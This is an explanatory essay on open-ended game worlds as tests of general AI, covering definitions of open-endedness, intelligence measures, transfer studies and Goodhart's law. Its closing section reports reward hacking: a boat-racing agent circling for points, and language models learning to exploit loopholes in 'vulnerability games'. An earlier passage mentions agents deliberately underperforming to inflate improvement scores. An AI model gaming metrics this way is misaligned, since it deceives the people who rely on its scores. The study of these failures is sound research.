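# Open-ended environments as tests of general AI, and the problem of fixed metrics

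## What makes an environment open-ended, and what makes a metric fixed

An open-ended environment is a game or simulated world that keeps producing situations, tasks or behaviour that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Such environments interest AI researchers who want to study general capability, which is the ability to do well, or learn to do well, on a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A high score on one game doesn't demonstrate this ability, because a program that plays one game superbly may be useless at everything else. A fixed metric is a scoring rule that is set in advance and known, at least in outline, to those being tested. Most tests of AI use one, including most tests in open worlds, and much of the debate over open-ended evaluation is about whether fixed metrics are compatible with open-endedness.

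### The vocabulary, from one Minecraft experiment

In Minecraft, a player walks through a computer-generated landscape of blocks, digs up materials and makes things from them. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which four copies of a language model had to kill the Ender Dragon, the monster whose defeat players treat as the game's end. Each copy is an agent, a system that observes an environment and acts in it over many steps. The environment was a newly generated world on Easy difficulty.

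Each agent played by writing a short JavaScript program, for instance to walk somewhere and mine all the iron nearby. A software library called Mineflayer ran the program in the game and returned text giving the player's position, health and belongings, or an error message. The agent read this text instead of seeing a screen, then wrote the next program.

This kind of software, which gives a model its observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions, is called a harness. A harness can do much of the task for the model. Mineflayer, for example, reports blocks hidden behind solid rock, which human players can't see, and an add-on plans routes around obstacles. Such differences can change scores considerably. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games with one harness and 99.9% with another. The line between agent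 and harness is also not always clear. Kenny's *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won a notoriously hard dungeon game using a harness that the model had written for itself.

*MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a Minecraft platform, defines each automatically scored task by five items: a goal in plain English, optional guidance, the initial conditions, a success function and, in a few cases, a reward function. The success function $f_S$ takes the current state of the world and returns 1 if the task is done and 0 if it isn't. The reward function $f_R$ returns a number for any state, so a learning program gets a signal long before it finishes. In the dragon experiment, the goal was to defeat the dragon, the initial condition was a fresh world, success meant that the server log recorded the kill, and the agents had no reward function.

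That yes-or-no reading of the log was the metric. Faldor and colleagues stated the goal in a single paragraph and told the agents that it was "the only criterion." The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 605 deaths, so the same run would have scored very poorly under a metric that counted deaths against them. A benchmark is a set of tasks together with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. One example is MineDojo, which has 1,581 automatically scored goals. Fan and colleagues recommend making 100 attempts at each of a smaller set of starter tasks and using the percentage of successes as the score. Once developers know such a rule, they can raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure, an effect called Goodhart's law.

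### Open worlds and open-endedness

An open world lets a player take many routes and do many things, whether or not anyone has set a goal. Minecraft is an example because, as Fan and colleagues point out, it has no specific reward to maximise and no fixed storyline. Calling a world open describes its layout and rules, while calling it open-ended is a claim about what it produces over time.

Researchers often conflate open-ended environments with open-ended learning. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), uses "open world games" for tests of whether an agent can keep exploring and reach goals in large worlds with little feedback. A test can fit that description even if its list of goals is entirely fixed. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) lists several game platforms, including NetHack, under open-endedness, which it describes as learning that continues with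 ever-increasing complexity. That label doesn't show that such learning happens on these platforms. *Autoverse* (2024), which introduced its own environment for open-ended learning, said that nobody had yet seen "any literally open-ended learning" in earlier ones.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gives the most precise definition in wide use. It defines a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

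The system $S$ produces a sequence of outputs, or artifacts, $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. These could be game levels, strategies or scientific papers. An observer $O$ who has seen the first $t$ artifacts has a statistical model, $\hat{X}_t$, for predicting a later one, $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad that prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any chance in the system's outputs. Novelty is then the condition

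$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at time $t$ and pick any future artifact $T$. Somewhere beyond it lies another, $T'$, that the observer would predict even worse. Learnability holds the artifact still and lets the knowledge grow:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

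An observer who has seen the history up to $t'$ predicts the same artifact better than one who has seen it only up to an earlier time $t$. Suppose that after ten artifacts, the observer's expected loss is 3 for the twentieth and 5 for the fortieth. The higher loss for the later artifact illustrates novelty. If seeing five more artifacts reduces the expected loss for the twentieth from 3 to 2, the reduction illustrates learnability.

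Whether a system is open-ended depends largely on the observer. A person who knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing novel in a Go program, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it. The observer also has a time horizon, so a system can be open-ended for a month and then stop. The observer's loss determines what counts as interesting, because it reflects which features the observer considers worth predicting. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss without knowledge of the system. Otherwise anyone could ignore the real outputs, invent better ones and declare the system open-ended.

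### Four hard cases

The definition correctly excludes a screen of random noise, even though the noise never repeats itself. Every frame comes from the same distribution, so for an observer with a given model, the thousandth frame is no harder to predict, on average, than the tenth, and the screen fails the novelty condition. Hughes and colleagues then imagine that someone keeps switching the screen to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. Each new channel can surprise the observer, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the screen fails the learnability condition instead.

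A game can have endless levels and still not be very open-ended. If a program builds every level from the same set of rooms and monsters, the levels may all differ, but someone who has played fifty can roughly predict what the five-hundredth will be like. In 2016, Banzhaf and colleagues proposed another way to separate variation from open-endedness. As *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) explains it, a change within one model of a system is variation, while open-endedness requires changes that force a new model or a new language for writing models. This distinction isn't settled, since *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a study of artificial life, uses the same scheme but counts variation as a kind of open-ended novelty.

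Having a huge number of tasks seems to delay the loss of novelty without preventing it. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, which the training software ordered by how much the agent stood to learn from each. A human observer could see new abilities appear for about a month of training, but then novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore class AdA as open-ended over a finite horizon.

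Minecraft with the single goal of killing the dragon is harder to classify as open-ended or not, because the answer depends on what counts as an artifact. If the artifacts are the verdicts in the server log, there is only one, and repeating it would not be interesting. If they are the agents' methods, the run has a stronger claim to being open-ended. Three agents needed pearls from Endermen, tall creatures that attack anyone who looks at them, and built shelters with ceilings too low for the creatures to enter. Another agent located an underground stronghold by throwing two magic eyes from different spots and computing where their paths crossed. An observer new to the game could find these methods surprising and, in hindsight, sensible, though an experienced player would be surprised much less often.

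Either way, the goal limits how long the novelty lasts. By Faldor and colleagues' counts, the players ran 2,783 programs before the win and 56 afterward, though the session continued for about another day. One run proves little, but this drop is what one would expect from agents that have already met their only criterion.

Of the four, a world whose players build new games has the best claim to being open-ended. One player might lay out a racecourse, another might start taking bets on the races, and soon the players have a league with a rulebook. Each addition changes what an observer has to model, and knowing the earlier games helps with the later ones. The talk abstract *Endless Frontiers?*, from a workshop on learning in artificial open worlds, suggests that agents could build new games too. It notes that the boundary between playing a game and constructing a world is not well defined,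 and that the same learning set-up has been used both to play SimCity and to design game levels.

This case is also the hardest for the definition. An observer who had decided beforehand to measure loss only on predicting where players would put blocks would miss the betting altogether. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated society of language-model agents, raises this difficulty for most definitions of open-endedness. Researchers have to name what they will track, but the system produces kinds of novelty that nobody could fully anticipate. The Lenia study goes further and suggests that no predefined measure will capture truly open-ended behaviour. Hughes and colleagues disagree and think measurement is both possible and important, with people or language models judging novelty and learnability. Such judges probably help, since a person can notice a kind of novelty that nobody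 listed, but the result then depends on how good the judge is.

### An objection from the agent's side

This account defines open-endedness from an observer's point of view. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring any information that improves its performance. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to test capability.

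Their alternative starts from reward. They work with bandits, which are simple environments where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. The agent does not know the parameter $\theta$, which determines each action's average reward, $\bar{r}_\theta$. For an expected reward of $\rho$, they define the "bit-equivalent"

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar{r}_\theta(A)]\ \ge\ \rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta;A).$$

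Here $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ is the mutual information between the parameter and the chosen action $A$, roughly how much knowledge of the environment the choice uses. The infimum is the least such knowledge needed to earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the run, grows at least in proportion to time. This requires that there is always more useful knowledge to acquire and that the agent can acquire it at a steady rate.

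Some environments that look boundless fail this test. With a finite number of actions, $B_\rho$ can never exceed the logarithm of that number. Even infinitely many actions may not be enough. If the actions' average rewards are independent draws from one distribution, like an endless row of unrelated slot machines, the average bit-equivalent after $T$ steps is at most $\log T$. Zhu and Van Roy construct a bandit that passes. Its actions are combinations drawn from an infinite list of components, so what an agent learns about one component stays useful in every later combination that includes it. A version with only win-or-lose rewards also passes, so an unbounded score is not necessary. These theorems are about bandits, where the agent's actions don't change the world, as they do in Minecraft. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a world's size is evidence that it is open-ended.

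### World, tasks and criterion

"Open" can describe three parts of an evaluation. The world is open if it allows many routes and activities. The set of tasks is open if people or agents can keep adding to it. The criterion of success is open if nobody has decided beforehand what counts as doing well. Each can be open or fixed independently of the others. For example, a chessboard is a fixed world, but a prize for the most beautiful checkmate would have an open criterion.

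| Environment | World | Set of tasks | Criterion of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fixed | Fixed: win the game | Fixed: checkmate |
| Atari games | Fixed within each game | Fixed: a list of games | Fixed: points |
| NetHack | Partly open: a new dungeon each time | Usually fixed: finish the game | Fixed: the game records a win |
| Minecraft, dragon run | Open | Fixed: one goal | Fixed: a line in the server log |
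| Minecraft, free building | Open | Open: players choose | Open: no formula for a good house |
| Simulated society | Open: agents alter it | Open: no task set | Open: an observer interprets afterwards |

Minecraft has two rows because the game determines only the first column. Fan and colleagues include 1,560 "creative" tasks in MineDojo, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, and omit the success function from their notation for these tasks. The society in the last row comes from *TerraLingua*. Its agents must find food, live for a limited time and leave behind written artifacts that later agents can use and extend. They have no preset objective, and a separate language model, which the project calls the AI Anthropologist, studies the logs without intervening.

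The columns describe how people set up a test, so they do not determine whether its outputs are open-ended in the sense of Hughes and colleagues. Their first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Its world, task and criterion were as fixed as those of chess, yet in training it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from. A system with a fixed metric can evidently produce open-ended results, at least in a narrow domain and for a while. Opening up the world does not make the metric any less fixed. *Endless Frontiers?* warns that the features that make a good benchmark also produce brittle agents, and that forcing open-world games into the usual reward-based framework is unlikely to be the best way forward.

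Game-playing AI has developed largely by opening the first two columns. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this history from the chess and checkers programs of the 1950s, each of which played a single game. General game playing, from 2005, required one solver to play different games from their formal rules. By 2015 deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, could play a suite of Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Minecraft became a research platform with Malmo in 2016, followed by MineRL in 2019, which added human demonstrations and a competition to obtain a diamond, and by MineDojo in 2022. In 2020 Procgen varied the levels of 16 games by algorithm and showed the gap between memorising levels and coping with new ones. Voyager, in 2023, had a language model write Minecraft programs and save the useful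 ones as skills, and in 2026 language-model agents finished both Minecraft and NetHack. Luo and colleagues caution that reuse across games can mean different things. DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that collected Minecraft diamonds from scratch, used one training configuration for more than 150 tasks but learned a separate policy for each. The dragon team ran on a general-purpose coding agent not built for Minecraft, though its model had already learned a great deal about the game from its training data.

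## The argument that games and simulated worlds reveal general capability

The agents that killed the Ender Dragon ran on a general-purpose coding agent, so it is tempting to read their win as a sign of general capability. That reading depends on an argument with three premises:

1. General capability is performance, or speed of learning, over a wide range of tasks.
2. Games and simulated worlds supply such a range cheaply and safely.
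3. What an agent can do there carries over to other tasks.

Researchers have defended the first two largely by reasoning about definitions and about what games are like. Only experiments can settle the last.

### Capability as a weighted sum

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turn this into a formula:

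$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and numerical rewards. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. $E$ is the set of all environments of this kind that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit of program length halves the environment's weight.

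Some environments must get more weight than others, because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments so that agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, do well on average.

Suppose there were only three environments: a coin-guessing game with a complexity of 2 bits, a small maze with 3 and chess with 6. (Real values would be far larger.) A generalist earns 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in them, while a chess program earns 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. Their scores are

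$$\Upsilon_{\text{generalist}} = \tfrac{0.8}{4} + \tfrac{0.6}{8} + \tfrac{0.1}{64} \approx 0.277, \qquad \Upsilon_{\text{chess}} = \tfrac{0.1}{4} + \tfrac{0.1}{8} + \tfrac{1.0}{64} \approx 0.053 .$$

The chess program's perfect record in the hardest game adds less than 0.016 to its total. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic learner. That learner only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, but it ranks higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many different environments.

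### Capability as efficient learning

A high score across many tasks does not show how the agent achieved it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this matters more for machines than for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used broader abilities to learn it. But a machine can play well because engineers built in the knowledge, or because it practised on an enormous scale.

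His example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the team game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gets out of what it already knew and what it has practised. For a system that has to reach a set level of skill on each task, his formula is

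$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right].$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in some chosen scope. $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value someone places on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, meaning a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability. The remaining three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest adequate solution:

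- $P$, for priors, is how much of that information the system had at the start.
- $E$, for experience, is how much relevant and new information it received in training. A slow learner can run this above 1, because the same lesson counts again each time it is still news to the system.
- $GD$, for generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution remains unexplained by the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

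With one task, one curriculum that has probability 1, and value and skill both set to 1, a novice with $P=0.1$, $E=0.4$ and $GD=0.5$ scores $0.5/0.5 = 1$. A veteran that reaches the same skill with $P=0.6$, $E=0.9$ and $GD=0.1$ scores $0.1/1.5$, or about 0.07.

A similar pair of agents could be tested in the coin game, the maze and chess. The veteran arrives prepared and earns 0.9 in each, while the novice has to learn as it goes and earns 0.6. The veteran scores higher on universal intelligence (0.352 against 0.234), and no change of weights could reverse this, because the veteran is ahead in every environment. Chollet's measure can rank the novice first because it divides by what went into the agent beforehand, whereas Legg and Hutter count only the reward earned from the moment the agent enters an environment.

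Legg and Hutter have a partial defence against Chollet's criticism. They say that solving a hard problem immediately depends more on experience than on intelligence, and no agent can arrive prepared for infinitely many environments. But the criticism is most serious for the tests that people can build, because these have a finite list of games, and developers who know the list can prepare for every game on it.

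Chollet's own measure is hard to use. Neither formula is computable, since both depend on shortest programs that no general procedure can find. In practice, nobody can say how much of a Minecraft solution a language model learned from its training text. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, which would rule out most comparisons between people and language models. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it.

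The choice between the two probably depends on the question. The amount of practice a system needed matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how it will handle work that nobody prepared it for, but an employer who only wants to know what it can do today has little reason to care.

### What games supply

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence but left a practical test for later. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed building one from games. Games come with a score, so researchers don't have to invent a measure of success. They are also designed for people to learn gradually, so a weak agent can make some progress and a strong one has room to improve. Testing agents in games is cheaper, faster and more varied than testing them on physical robots. A Super Mario competition of the time could run a couple of hundred games per second.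 Simulated worlds are also safer, as *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a report on a Google DeepMind game-playing agent, points out.

Schaul and colleagues' test would write each game in a game description language, a notation that a program can turn into a playable game. A game's complexity is then

$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu),$$

where $l$ is the length of its description and $\tau$ is the computing time that one round takes. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this is something a computer can work out. The tester draws games at random, with each extra unit of complexity halving a game's chance of selection, and averages the agent's scores. The estimate improves the longer the test runs.

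Each game has a practice phase and a scored phase, and the agent decides when to switch permanently from one to the other. The designers wanted to prevent agents from playing badly on purpose at first, which would raise their scores if the test measured improvement between early and late attempts. Averaging all attempts would prevent this but penalize exploration. Letting the agent end its own practice avoids both problems, and because the time budget is fixed, learning quickly is still an advantage.

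Under this scheme, how the games are weighted can decide the test's result. Every extra unit of length in a game's definition halves its chance of selection, and the length depends on the language used. Schaul and colleagues note that tic-tac-toe takes two pages to define in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition, but only six lines in a language called Ludi. A tester using Ludi would therefore draw the same game far more often.

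The same problem affects the original formula. Suppose the reference computer has chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit to describe, the coin game 5 and the maze 6. The generalist from the first example now scores 0.084 and the chess program 0.505, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. But in the later paper *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective" because of this dependence.

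Even with an agreed reference machine, the heavy weight given to simple games is open to question. Schaul and colleagues reply that there are many more complex games than simple ones, so the complex ones together carry substantial weight. This reply looks weak for the original formula because, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights.

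Schaul and colleagues have a better answer to the worry that most randomly drawn games will be pointless. They point out that impossible and trivial games don't affect how agents rank, because every agent fails the impossible ones and every minimally competent agent solves the trivial ones.

The weights could instead be based on human interests. Chollet argues for this openly because he thinks a measure of intelligence makes sense only relative to a chosen scope. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, would favour the games that people are most likely to create and spread. This choice is no more objective than the choice of a reference machine, but people can at least inspect it and argue about it. The weights matter little when one agent is ahead in nearly every environment, but they strongly affect which one scores highest when agents have different strengths.

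### When the rules change

Differences between games may also be the wrong kind of variety for testing general capability. In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) object that games with fixed rules lack the unforeseen change of the real world. Game-playing research has mostly dealt with uncertainty about what an action does, which a player can resolve through practice, and with chance events such as dice rolls, whose odds a player can learn. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for a third kind, where there is no basis for calculating a probability.

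"Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI Testbeds" defines such games as ones whose rewards, available actions, observations and rules for what each move leads to can all change abruptly at any point. Its example is a chess game in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop, which makes everything an agent has learned about the value of positions unreliable.

They also sketch a test in which an agent would train on standard chess and then face variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting position. After training on the variants, it would have to play poker or backgammon. It would see perhaps five to ten demonstration games of each new set-up and would have no simulator in which to search for good moves. They propose this test but report no results from it.

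The objection is right about most existing game benchmarks, and Legg and Hutter shared the intuition behind it. They remarked that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it. But their formula already covers rule changes, because an environment's next response can depend on everything that has happened so far. "Chess until move 30, then something else" is therefore another environment, and it gets less weight than plain chess because it takes longer to describe.

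Building a test of this kind is harder than defining one, because someone has to program the rule changes. Chollet noted that when a benchmark generates new game levels by algorithm, developers who have the generator can use it to produce unlimited training data. A generator of rule changes would have the same weakness unless its makers kept it secret. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games suggest that recent models can work out rules they haven't been told. Noticing that a familiar rule no longer holds is a somewhat different skill, and a test of unknown but stable rules doesn't measure it.

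### Does skill in games carry over?

Past research gives some reason to doubt this argument. Researchers once argued that progress in chess would produce techniques for real-world problems, but Schaul and colleagues say it didn't. Togelius, one of those colleagues, later concluded that researchers should test AI on many games because skill at one doesn't transfer to others, as GoodAI's *Learning to Learn with Video Games* (2022) explains. The situation is different for agents built on language models because they start each game with a great deal of general knowledge.

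SIMA 2 is one of the most ambitious tests of transfer between games. It is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model that sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse, without any hidden information from the game. The SIMA Team trained it on seven commercial games and three research environments. On tasks in those environments, it roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players, though it was weaker at gathering resources and at combat. The comparison with humans needs some care because they had to work within the agent's time limits, some as short as three seconds, and often ran out of time.

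The SIMA Team tested its agent on games outside the training set, using ASKA, a Viking survival game, and 50 Minecraft tasks from MineDojo, each in 15 starting configurations. The human baseline came from people who played video games but had never played either of these. The team describes the agent's generalisation to unseen environments as robust.

The design of the tests limits what SIMA 2's results can show about general capability. SIMA 2 had not been trained to play Minecraft, but Gemini, the model it is built on, had already been trained on a lot of material about the game, and the team chose the tasks partly to see how far that knowledge would help. ASKA, first released in June 2024, is a cleaner test, but it shares gathering, crafting, building, menus and combat with the training games. The team also tried SIMA 2 in a story-driven game and in photorealistic worlds generated by another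 AI model, but assessed it there only qualitatively.

Luo and colleagues' survey summarises several experiments from 2026 that measured transfer between games. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on 307 hours of play in adapted web games, and its progress on a separate game benchmark rose from 30.0% to 53.1%. Yi and colleagues trained a small model on two or three browser games and tested it on two others. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, while the alternatives completed at most 19 and 12. On a longer task, it led in one game (39.4% progress against 24.3%) but not in the other (58.0% against 59.6%).

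Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of data, the diversity of worlds and model size across 120 configurations. Training on more diverse worlds improved performance in related worlds but helped little in distant ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that skill with the interface transfers most widely, and knowledge of particular worlds less so. If so, some of what looks like general capability in a new game may be familiarity with moving a camera and opening menus.

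Transfer to tasks outside games is a stricter requirement. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports a direct test in which a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on simplified versions of either Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, or Tetris. The model then took tests in planning how to rearrange blocks (Blocksworld), using a simulated online shop (WebShop), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and writing database queries (BIRD).

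| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K, one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Some skill clearly transferred beyond the game, since scores also rose in WebShop, which has no boxes or falling tiles. But scores didn't improve in mathematics, and they fell on database queries. Sokoban training more than tripled the score on the 2D version of Blocksworld but didn't raise it on the text version, which suggests that the model had learned to handle grids more than to plan. The new tests used the same prompt format as the training, so familiarity with the format may account for part of the gains. These results come from one small model, and larger ones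 may behave differently.

Other studies test whether models that do well in games also do well elsewhere. *lmgame-Bench* compared eight models' game results with their scores on 20 established benchmarks. Sokoban results correlated with mathematics and coding scores, while results in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game full of dialogue, correlated with scores on language tests. A formula that combined five kinds of benchmark predicted the models' ranking well in Sokoban (a correlation of 0.93) but poorly in the number puzzle 2048 (0.25). With five predictors and only eight models, even the good fit could be largely due to chance.

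*LLM CHESS* (2025) found a correlation of 0.686 between models' chess ratings and their scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The p-value was 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the two figures imply a sample of about seven models. The best model's chess rating was only 758, roughly that of an average online player, while such models were beating most people in programming contests. Models that rank higher in a game can therefore also rank higher in coding, even when their levels of skill in the two are very different.

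Game-based tests don't always track the abilities one might expect. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) reports that scores on a reference game, in which players must communicate about which item is meant, correlated at 0.62 with a test of emotional intelligence but at −0.33 with a test of social reasoning.

Positive correlations between game scores and other test scores are weak evidence for the argument. Larger models with more training tend to do better at most things, so almost any two tests will rank them similarly. To show that games reveal something about general capability, a study would have to find that adding game scores to ordinary benchmarks improves predictions of performance on tasks outside the games.

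The outside tasks would also have to include real-world ones. In 2019, Chollet called on benchmark designers to establish a test's validity by measuring how success on it relates to success on a range of real-world tasks. The studies above compare game scores only with results on other games, exams or simulations. WebShop is the closest of these to everyday work, and the model trained on Sokoban scored only 19.1 on it.

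## How optimising a score separates it from what it was meant to measure

Even if a game score predicted how well AI systems do outside games, it could stop doing so once developers started working to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which in its popular version says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the original version in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity usually breaks down when someone relies on it "for control purposes." *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites his remark in its survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents.

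Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They call the thing someone cares about the goal, $G$, and the number that stands in for it the metric, $M$. Each mechanism has an easy example in games:

- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The winner of a Tetris tournament is probably a good player, but has probably also had better luck with the pieces than most.
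- Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches scores far outside the range where anyone checked the metric. Among ordinary Minecraft players, those who survive longest are probably the more skilled. Among a million programs, the longest survivor may be one that walls itself into a hole and never moves.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between metric and goal. Minecraft players in diamond armour tend to be experienced, because diamonds are hard to get. Giving the armour to a beginner doesn't make the beginner experienced.
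- Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with its own aims. If a Minecraft server pays players for every monster they kill, hoping to make the landscape safer, some players will build a dark room where monsters keep appearing and collect the money there. Manheim and Garrabrant's version is a story from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

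The mechanisms often occur together, but they need different remedies. Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck, but the program in the hole will survive just as long every time. Keeping the payment rule secret would discourage monster farms but would not reduce the effect of lucky Tetris pieces.

### The best of 100 entrants

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect the most fundamental, because every inexact metric produces it, even if nobody cheats and the errors average out to zero. Their model is

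$$M = G + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random error. Imagine a contest with 100 programs, each of which gets a score equal to its skill plus its luck. Skill and luck are independent, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. On average, the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about $2.5 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$.

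How much of that is skill? For normally distributed skill and error, the expected skill of a program with score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, m .$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's skill averages only about 1.8. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 instead, the average winning score rises to about 5.6, but the fraction falls to one fifth and the winner's average skill drops to about 1.1. In both contests the most skilled entrant has a skill of about 2.5 but usually doesn't win.

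*Embedded Agency* describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Anyone who knows how noisy the contest is can reduce the 3.5 to 1.8. A second contest would also correct the score, since the winner would keep its skill but not its luck. But reducing every score by the same fraction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the wrong program may still win.

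### Agents that find the loophole

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of an agent exploiting its score. The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning. People who play the game try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

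The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players, and more than it could have earned by finishing the course normally. Points were probably a reasonable measure of racing for people who were trying to win. Training took the agent into a part of the game where points no longer measured racing well, so this looks mainly like extremal Goodhart.

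DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to reward shaping, which gives an agent small rewards on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based" (roughly, dependent on changes in the agent's position). If the boat had gained points for moving forward along the course and lost them for moving back, a full circle would have earned nothing.

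That fix requires someone to notice the problem first. OpenAI also suggested that an agent could learn what a racing game normally rewards from many similar games. But it warned that an agent used to small penalties for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as minor where the stakes were higher.

Unlike the boat, which had no concept of a test, language models have read a great deal about tests and can look for the answers. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models with reinforcement learning in four "vulnerability games", each with a built-in loophole, such as a poor proxy metric or a chance for the model to evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

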